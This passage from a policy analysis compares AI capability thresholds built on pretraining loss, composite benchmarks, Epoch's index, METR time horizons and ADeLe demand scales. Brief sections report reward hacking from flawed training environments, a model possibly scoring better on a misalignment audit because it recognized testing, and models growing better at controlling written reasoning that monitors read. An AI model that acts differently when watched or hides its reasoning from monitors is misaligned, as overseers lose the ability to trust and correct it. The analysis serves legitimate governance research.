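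OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the tokenizer is easy. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would be enough. Choosing the text is harder. A shared sample has to stay secret, because a model trained on it will predict it unusually well. Companies also have little reason to give rivals the private code that makes a good test. An outside body could hold the text and run each company's model on it, but it would need access to unreleased models before their final training.

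Until then, people can compare only the shapes of the curves. A company could still set limits for its own models, and Mowshowitz thinks the path of loss within one family of models matters most at first. But the company would have to measure loss the same way each time. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change.

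### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's curve appeared in Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. 凤凰网 gives the figures:

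| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

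Kaplan also argues that a developer could raise its loss with almost no downside. Developers normally reduce the size of each adjustment to the model toward the end of training, which lowers the loss. They could change that schedule, add other training goals, or use test text whose format differs from the training text. The model's loss might then stay well above the limit, while the model performs just as well after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so they wouldn't complain. By contrast, a developer could lower its score on a broad capability index only by making a worse product or lying about it.

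A model could be extremely capable and still have infinite loss. If it never outputs the letter Z, for example, it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately worsening a model's loss on a known dataset would be trivial, though he thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. They could take a small pretrained model and train it much more on tasks. They might also move ordinary text prediction into this later stage, where the cap would not apply.

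### Which kind of training is riskier

Kaplan thinks this shift would be dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. A mistake in one can teach a model to pursue high scores by bad means, and more intensive training amplifies the mistake. In Anthropic's experience, stronger pretrained models also generalize better from training in good behavior.

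His main evidence is an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same round of post-training. The audit scored misaligned behavior, and lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The order fits Kaplan's argument, but the evidence is weak. It comes from four models at one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, which could also explain its low score.

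OpenAI has almost the reverse concern, that better pretraining lets a model do more without writing anything down. When reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason in writing, monitors can read much of the reasoning behind its gains. On this view, it matters less that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the jump from GPT-4o to o3, because much of that jump came from reasoning that people could inspect.

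Both companies have seen signs of the problem. OpenAI found that its models could complete more tasks without written reasoning as loss fell, and that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors. That should help when monitors are judging a model's actions, but much less when they need to read reasoning that the model didn't write down.

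Neither side has shown that its preferred kind of training is safer. Pachocki himself says it is getting harder to keep written reasoning free of training pressure, because models now use it while talking to people and other AI systems. A limit on pretraining loss would make sense only if developers also limited, or at least closely watched, the training that follows.

### How much a cap would slow progress

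Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would still happen under a cap on pretraining loss. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, correcting for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date.

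Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by about 6.9 points a year. The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (52%, range 35% to 75%) would have continued even if loss had not changed. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which partly answers Ord's concern about code.

Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave like open ones. The slowdown may be even smaller, because the companies in his sample were free to improve pretraining, and under a cap they would probably move people and chips to post-training, as Kaplan predicts.

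In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to limiting models instead of research. Companies that obey a cap can keep discovering better training methods, so AI capability could jump suddenly when the cap ends or someone steals the methods. He would rather cap the compute available for AI development or delay the use of new models.

Some METR staff were more favorable. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible systems for pacing AI. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it was much better than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from efficiency gains.

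### Anthropic's alternative

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three measurements: a composite capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain in it. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to host such evaluators. Companies would also wait some days before using a new model to develop more capable ones.

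The two plans overlap considerably, since Pachocki also wanted "other measurements" alongside perplexity, but they differ on how much weight to give a single low loss figure. In Kaplan's plan, a sharp fall in loss would be a reason to test a model more closely before and after reinforcement learning, much as a high compute count would be for Heim and Koessler.

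## Composite benchmark scores compared with a reference model

A composite capability score combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Unlike pretraining loss, it reflects what the model gained from reinforcement learning. It also lets a regulator set a threshold without referring to human skill levels. The regulator chooses an existing model as a reference and applies the rules to every model that scores at least as high.

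*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, works out how the European Union could compare a model's composite benchmark score with a reference model's to identify models with "high-impact capabilities". The EU AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

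### From four scores to one

The study's worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro tests broad knowledge with ten-option multiple-choice questions, and GPQA-diamond contains science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems. Hobbhahn and colleagues collected results for 33 models, the newest from early 2025.

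The method first standardizes the scores. For each benchmark, it subtracts the average of the 33 models from each model's score, then divides by a measure of how widely the scores varied. This makes scores on easy and hard tests comparable.

Hobbhahn and colleagues then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the standardized scores on which the models differ most. This sum, called the first principal component, is informative because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. It accounted for 69% of the variation in scores, and the second component accounted for 18%. The researchers interpret the first component as general capability.

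Both steps reduce to one formula, with each benchmark result written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

Here M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G its result on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which put the line at 0.99. The table compares GPT-4o with an invented model.

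| Benchmark | Invented model's result | Contribution to score | GPT-4o's result | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.70 | 1.61 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.90 | 1.78 | 0.902 | 1.79 |
| Total, minus 5.25 | | 1.60 | | 0.98 |

(GPT-4o scores 0.98 here instead of 0.99 because the published coefficients are rounded.) The invented model is above the line even though it scores slightly lower than GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, because its higher mathematics score more than offsets the difference. That is reasonable for a measure of general ability, but it would be a weakness if the danger came from knowledge rather than mathematics.

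The four benchmarks carry almost equal weight once standardized, between 23% and 26% each. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest a plain average as an alternative that is easier to explain. The invented model averages 0.70 and GPT-4o 0.64, so the result is the same.

### How reliable the ranking is

The ranking doesn't depend much on the exact choice of benchmarks. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one of the four, fewer than one in twenty pairs of models switched order. Small differences still matter for models near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have brought it level with GPT-4o.

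Flawed testing can distort scores much more. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.66, far below many weaker models, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. A regulator who relied on that figure would have exempted one of the strongest models in the table. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the error and describe the exercise as a proof of concept, but elicitation problems in the underlying benchmarks will always affect a composite score.

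A benchmark threshold and a compute threshold can also cover different models. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the European compute threshold but its composite benchmark score was just 0.52, so only the compute rule would cover it.

### Testing in stages

Running every benchmark on every model would waste money, so the study proposes three stages. The percentages are only illustrative.

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% needs no more testing.
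2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the cutoffs are 40% and 45%.
3. A model that passes both stages takes the remaining tests, and the developer calculates its overall score.

The invented model would reach the third stage. In the full proposal, that stage also includes small subsets of two costlier benchmarks, SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, which test whether a model can work as an agent on software and machine learning problems. As a rough guide, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

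The study recommends that the regulator update the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. It also recommends dropping a benchmark once it is saturated, meaning that the top three models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

### What happens when the benchmarks saturate

The four benchmarks in the formula are now largely saturated. Even in the study's own data, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

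A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90, so today's leading models would cluster just below that. The formula could still show that they are better than GPT-4o, but it could not support a higher threshold that separates them from one another.

Replacing the benchmarks is difficult because a test hard enough for today's best models may be so hard for GPT-4o that it scores close to zero. That score would be almost no help in working out where the old threshold falls on the new scale. A regulator therefore needs some way to connect old tests to new ones.

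### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index compares models that took different tests by using item response theory, a method education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Suppose one model took only easy tests and another took only hard ones. If other models took some of both, their results show how much harder the second set is, so the index can place the first two models on the same scale.

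Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly results improve as capability rises. When capability equals difficulty, the expected result is 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should therefore get about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit thousands of such results.

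The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Each model now has a range of plausible scores as well as a single figure.

Composite scores remain useful after individual benchmarks saturate, as long as someone keeps producing harder tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark results are between 10% and 90%. A model that got nearly everything right would have no score, so a threshold based on these scores could miss the most capable models, which it is meant to catch.

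A single score also hides differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, acknowledges that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. It found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. Two models with the same score could therefore differ considerably in a skill that matters for safety.

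### Anthropic's version

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for its own index. According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page about the organization, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on Anthropic's index are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch AI's. A law that set a limit of 160, for example, would have to specify which index the limit applied to.

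Anthropic's index has been most useful for measuring the pace of progress. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR had no decisive evidence but thought AI had probably driven much of the gain. Outsiders cannot easily check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

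The estimate is directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. But a rise from 130 to 140 may not represent the same real improvement as a rise from 140 to 150, because the spacing of the scores depends on the statistical model. It is also easy to see a small acceleration where there is none. When the Rosetta Stone paper simulated steady progress, its detection method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study, so a flag alone would not settle whether the threshold had been crossed.

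### METR's index and the time horizon

METR's own index, the MCI, appears in a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR is better known for the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

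To calculate a model's time horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a figure of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, which GPT-5 usually finishes several times faster than a person.

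Models have since become too capable for the tasks to measure them reliably. In the spring of 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. It would have been nearly impossible to tell whether the model had crossed a threshold set within that range.

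Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay several experts to spend days or weeks on each one. Where it has no reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates of how long a task would take, or times from its own quality checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original set. The update also added open-ended tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

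The time horizon is still a human-referenced measure when the human time is estimated rather than measured. It uses hours instead of job titles, but it shares some of the weaknesses of human skill tiers. For instance, the result depends on whom METR hires. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the particular task, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project.

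These choices can change the result substantially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If time horizons double every four months, that would shift the date at which models cross a fixed threshold by about five months. The speed of the trend, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

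The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

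An index like Epoch AI's avoids these problems because it infers a test's difficulty from the results of the models that took it. But its scores aren't in a unit that people understand. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes charts that convert it into expected benchmark results. The Rosetta Stone paper goes further and converts its scores into time horizons, which reintroduces a comparison with humans to explain a measure that doesn't depend on one.

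### Which score is dangerous?

A composite score shows how a model compares with other models, but not which score is dangerous. GPT-4o's score of 0.99 doesn't correspond to any known change in what a model could help someone do. Hobbhahn and colleagues picked GPT-4o arbitrarily as the reference model, and suggested that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice.

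They answer that the method works with any reference model, and that the regulator must choose one on legal, policy and risk grounds. The choice makes a large difference. Nine of the 33 models are on or above the line when the reference is GPT-4o, but only two are when it is o1-preview, which scored 2.79. The invented model from the table falls well below the o1-preview line.

Choosing the reference model on risk grounds requires evidence that the benchmarks don't provide. Suppose separate tests showed that o1-preview was the weakest model able to give serious help with a biological weapon. The composite score would then be an easy way to find other models that probably have the same ability. This would work only if that ability rises with general capability, and the score could miss a specialized biology model that is poor at mathematics and programming.

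A reference model chosen for its risk also fits badly with the six-monthly update. Hobbhahn and colleagues would raise the threshold as models improve, because the Act's definition covers only models that are among the most advanced. Some models would then drop out of the category, but, as with a compute threshold that rises over time, they would be no less dangerous than before. A regulator who wanted to track both the most advanced models and the dangerous ones would need two thresholds, one that rises with the leading models and one that stays at the level where the danger began.

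## Rating tasks by the cognitive demands they make

The ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) method separately measures the skills that a composite score combines. Researchers rate how much a task demands of each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, then estimate the highest level of each demand that a model can meet. A regulator could compare the task's demands with the model's estimated abilities without asking whether the model resembles a novice or an expert.

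Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented the method in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and a later version appeared in *Nature* on April 1, 2026. They designed it to explain why models fail and predict where they will succeed, not to set safety thresholds. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, the method can explain why researchers long disagreed about whether AI models can reason. Its ratings showed that the researchers' tests demanded very different levels of reasoning.

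### The 18 scales

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, spatial reasoning and understanding what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences, and of everyday facts that most people in a society pick up.

The other two cover things that make a task harder without requiring more skill. "Volume" is how long the task takes. A model that gets 90% of simple additions right will get a set of ten entirely right only about 35% of the time, even though no single addition is harder. "Atypicality" is how unlikely it is that the task has appeared in textbooks or on the internet, since a model could have memorized the answer from there. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess, measured as the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

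Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three example tasks per level. A task can be high on one scale and zero on another. In one psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Working out where Sally will look for the marble might rate a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

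OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. For each question and scale, it received the rubric and the question, reasoned step by step, and output a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced nearly 290,000 ratings.

To check these ratings, five of the preprint's authors rated 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. They then met to settle their larger disagreements. Their agreement with one another before the meeting averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good, and the agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86. Agreement between people was weakest for knowledge of the social sciences (0.70), and agreement with GPT-4o was weakest for knowledge of the applied sciences (0.75). The raters had helped to develop the method, so outsiders might agree less.

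The ratings also show that many benchmarks don't measure what their names suggest. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a model could fail a "reasoning" threshold based on that exam because it lacked knowledge.

### From success rates to an ability profile

To measure a model, researchers run it on all the questions and draw a curve for each scale, showing how the model's success rate falls as the demand rises. They can't just average the results at each level, because a question with a logic demand of 2 might also require level-5 chemistry. A model that failed it for lack of chemistry knowledge would look bad at easy logic.

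Questions that make only one demand would be ideal but are rare, so Zhou and colleagues leave a question out of a scale's curve if any of its other demands has a higher level. The question with level-2 logic and level-5 chemistry doesn't count toward the logic curve, but does count toward the curve for knowledge of the natural sciences.

This rule discards most of the data. For natural science knowledge, it left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on these questions. The curve crossed 50% success at a demand of 4.3, which is the model's ability on this scale. Llama would probably answer most level-4 questions correctly and most level-5 questions incorrectly. The model's 18 abilities make up its ability profile.

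An ability is more stable than an average score. Llama got 62% of those questions right. If someone added hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions to the test, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The ability also depends only on Llama's own results, whereas a principal-component score can change when researchers add other models to the comparison.

The rule for discarding questions doesn't separate abilities completely. Demands tend to rise together in existing benchmarks, so a level-4 logic question often has several other demands at level 3 or 4. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement to the *Nature* version that this can make the estimates less accurate.

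### How well the ratings predict success

The preprint reports profiles for 15 models. They range from Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model that got 10% of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. The others include five Llama models and four small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning training had more effect on logical and quantitative reasoning, on picking out relevant information, and on understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested understanding of other minds. An ability profile shows which kind of improvement a model has received, which a compute total does not.

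Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict success on individual questions. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor that used a question's ratings but not its text. They compared it with a version of Llama trained to predict success from the full text, and with a predictor based on a numerical summary of the question's words.

The table shows how well the three predictors distinguished successes from failures, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. The score is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

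| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Llama reading the text | Summary of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The predictor based on demand ratings did as well as the much larger Llama predictor on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. Its predicted probabilities of success differed from actual success rates by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. Its performance on new benchmarks is the best evidence that the scales capture something real about difficulty, since a predictor using arbitrary ratings would not work on benchmarks it was not trained on.

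The results are less encouraging for the predictions that matter most to safety. A dangerous task will probably differ from anything in the 20 benchmarks, and regulators will care most about the strongest models. For o1, the strongest model tested, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the general decline to too few very hard questions and too little variety in how demands were combined. More data might fix both problems, but someone would first have to write questions that resemble dangerous work.

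### Writing a danger line as a profile

Suppose evaluators rate a dangerous task on four scales and compare it with the profiles of two models. All the numbers are invented.

| Scale | Task's demand | Model A's ability | Model B's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Identifying relevant information | 4 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
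| Spatial reasoning | 3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The models have the same average, so a threshold based on one number would treat them alike. But Model B meets all four demands, while Model A falls short on identifying relevant information and will probably fail the task. A regulator could instead base the threshold on the task's demands, so that a model crosses it by scoring at least 4 in natural science knowledge, 3 in logical reasoning, 4 in identifying relevant information and 3 in spatial reasoning.

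A threshold like this also shows how a model might cross it. Model A lacks an ability that reasoning training improved in the models Zhou and colleagues tested, so its developer should measure that ability again after any further reasoning training. Evaluators can also rate a task without letting a model attempt it, which is safer for tasks such as making a pathogen.

A class of dangerous tasks would usually need more than one profile. An attacker might be able to reach the same result by a route that demands level-5 knowledge and level-3 reasoning, or by one that demands the reverse. Setting both thresholds at level 3 would catch models that can't complete either route, while setting both at level 5 would miss models that can complete one of them. The regulator would have to apply the rules to any model that meets either profile, and would still miss any route that nobody had thought of.

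Comparing the profiles also doesn't show how often a model that just meets the line would succeed. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on questions where the other demands are no higher. If a task put a model at its limit on four abilities at once, and failures on each were independent, the model would succeed only about 6% of the time. The failures are probably related, so the true rate should be higher. The trained predictor should estimate this rate better, because it was trained on questions that combine several demands.

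On the other hand, a success rate well below 50% may be dangerous enough. Suppose a model's success rate on one scale falls from 50% when the demand equals its ability to 10% when the demand is a level and a half higher. A model with an ability of 2.5 would then succeed on one in ten level-4 tasks. If each attempt had that chance, an attacker who could try ten times and recognize a success would have a 65% chance of getting one. For tasks that are easy to repeat, the ability threshold should therefore be well below the task's demand level. How far below depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker, which the ratings don't measure.

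### The people behind the levels

A threshold written this way doesn't mention novices or experts, but the scales behind it are partly defined by reference to people. The five levels of the knowledge scales roughly follow elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The Volume scale is based on the time a fully competent person would need. A threshold at level 4 (undergraduate) in natural science knowledge is therefore close to the "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's lower weapons threshold.

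Zhou and colleagues extended the idea to all 18 scales with a general convention. A task's level is the smallest number l for which at least 95% of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who gets it right. (The preprint has "highest" instead of "smallest", apparently by mistake, since a larger group is always more likely to include a success.) If p is the share of people who can do the task, the condition is:

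1 − (1 − p)^(10^l) ≥ 0.95

For the higher levels, p must therefore be at least about 3/10^l. A level-3 task is one that more than 3 in 1,000 people can do but fewer than 3 in 100. The preprint's rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1), gives one in 100 for level 3, which is within that range.

The researchers used statistics on educational attainment and their own judgment, rather than tests of thousands of people, to write rubrics that should roughly follow the convention. GPT-4o then assigned the levels by applying the rubrics, without any data on how people had done.

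The preprint also describes the levels as a ratio scale, like length or weight, so that a demand of 4 is twice a demand of 2. According to the preprint, doubling the demand halves the log odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). This can't be right for a curve that falls through 50%, because the log odds are zero at that point and halving a positive number never gives zero. The levels are therefore safer to use for ranking demands than for multiplying them.

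### Why nobody can sample the highest levels

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed tying the levels to measured human success rates. Their study, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is about how to decide when a model is capable and versatile enough to count as "general-purpose" under the EU AI Act. They would test models on four broad abilities: attention, comprehension and expression, forming concepts, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

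They suggest giving a few hundred questions per ability to people recruited online and adjusting the scale so that one person in 10^l can do a task at level l. One person in 1,000 could then do a level-3 task, compared with one in 100 under the preprint's rule of thumb. A threshold of 3 would therefore mean different things depending on which rule the regulator had adopted.

A few dozen people are enough to estimate the success rate on a question that one person in ten can answer. At level 5, only one person in 100,000 succeeds, so evaluators would have to test about 100,000 people to expect a single success, and there would still be a 37% chance that nobody succeeded. Burden and colleagues consider testing that many people clearly infeasible.

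To get around the problem, they suggest that evaluators could fit a curve to results on moderately hard questions and extend it to the harder ones. Evaluators could also have a language model pick out the hardest questions and give only those to experts, or recruit people who are likely to succeed. Tests of specialists can show that someone can do a task, but not how rare that ability is in the population. The high levels, which are the most likely to matter for danger, would therefore depend on extrapolation and expert judgment.

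The evaluators would also have to decide whom to test. People with scientific training will do better on science questions than a cross-section of the public, so the same question could be assigned a different level depending on which group was tested. Human skill tiers have the same recruitment problem, although here it would arise when evaluators set up the scale rather than every time they test a model.

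Burden and colleagues also tested cutoffs from 3.0 to 4.5 for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, not whether it is dangerous, and they don't recommend a particular one. They describe 4.0 as the point that captures models such as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o averages only 3.90 in their table.

A cutoff of 4.0 on the average would also include a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (4.13) and exclude Llama 3.1 405B (3.73). A compute threshold would do the opposite, so an ability measure can catch small distilled models that a compute threshold misses. But the four abilities leave out the knowledge scales, on which large models do best, so a regulator worried about weapons would need a different set of scales.

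### One level can mean very different things

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many people each level corresponds to in practice. They collected questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the PISA and TIMSS school tests and a reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They then had a language model rate the questions on the 18 scales.

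The people who took these tests did not represent the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to adjust the success rates. In one PISA question, 15-year-olds had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% got it right. The language model had to estimate what share of all people would get it right, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health.

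For each group of scales, Romero and colleagues fitted a line to find how much rarer success becomes with each level. Under the original convention, success should become ten times rarer per level on every scale. The last column below extends each result over four levels.

| Scale | How many times rarer per level | From level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original convention | 10 | 10,000 |
| Volume | 32 | about 1,000,000 |
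| Attention | 17 | about 87,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | about 2,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | about 670 |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | about 100 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | about 9 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | about 7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | about 2.5 |

Metacognition includes identifying relevant information and knowing what one doesn't know. By these estimates, only slightly fewer people can do a level-5 spatial task than a level-1 task, while almost nobody who can manage level 1 on Volume can manage level 5.

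The exact figures are unreliable. Some of the lines fit the data poorly, and the line for understanding other minds sloped the wrong way, probably because there were too few questions at the higher levels. The researchers also tested whether language models could predict a whole group's results from those of a subgroup. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 7 for using the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the subgroup's rate, so the language models added little or nothing. They did worst with countries such as Singapore, South Korea, Finland and Egypt, where their predictions barely correlated with the real results.

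Still, estimation error probably doesn't explain a range from 1.3 to 32. If the levels do differ this much, the difference affects any calculation that compares scales. An average like the one Burden and colleagues use treats a point of spatial reasoning as equal to a point of attention. The rule for discarding questions has the same problem. Under that rule, a question with a spatial demand of 4 and an attention demand of 3 counts as hard mainly because of the spatial demand, even though the attention demand may be the greater obstacle.

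The discarding rule has less effect on a danger threshold defined as a profile, because the profile compares a task's spatial demand only with a model's spatial ability. The rule still affects the threshold indirectly, because it helped produce the curves that the abilities come from.

### Defining a scale by people and reading it through them

Romero and colleagues argue that a scale can start from people without depending on them afterward. For example, one could choose the average human foot as a unit of length and then measure tables with it. Measuring more tables wouldn't require measuring more feet, and the tables' recorded lengths wouldn't change if people's feet grew.

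As long as the ADeLe rubrics stay fixed, a developer can measure a model without recruiting volunteers, and the result won't change because people have learned new skills or started using better tools. OpenAI's threshold for help to novices is exposed to such changes, because testing against it requires people who resemble those of 2021. Someone explaining an ADeLe threshold to a legislator might still describe level 4 as roughly undergraduate work, but the threshold would stay the same even if that comparison turned out to be inaccurate.

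If evaluators regularly adjusted the levels to new human data, the definition would depend on human skill again. A threshold of 4 could become stricter or looser because schools had improved or the population had aged. The choice of population would also matter more. Romero and colleagues point out that the world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, so a model can reach "human level" more easily against that population than against healthy, educated adults. A regulator would do better to write a rule that names a particular version of the rubrics, and to treat any new calibration as a guide to what the levels mean.

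The human convention also fails at the top of the scale. Zhou and colleagues plan to add a second set of rubrics for the hardest tasks, with levels from 5 to 10 and above. A level-10 task would require a group of ten billion people, which is more than are alive. The highest levels will need a definition based on the tasks themselves, and a scale for models that surpass every human needs those levels.

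### Long tasks and very capable models

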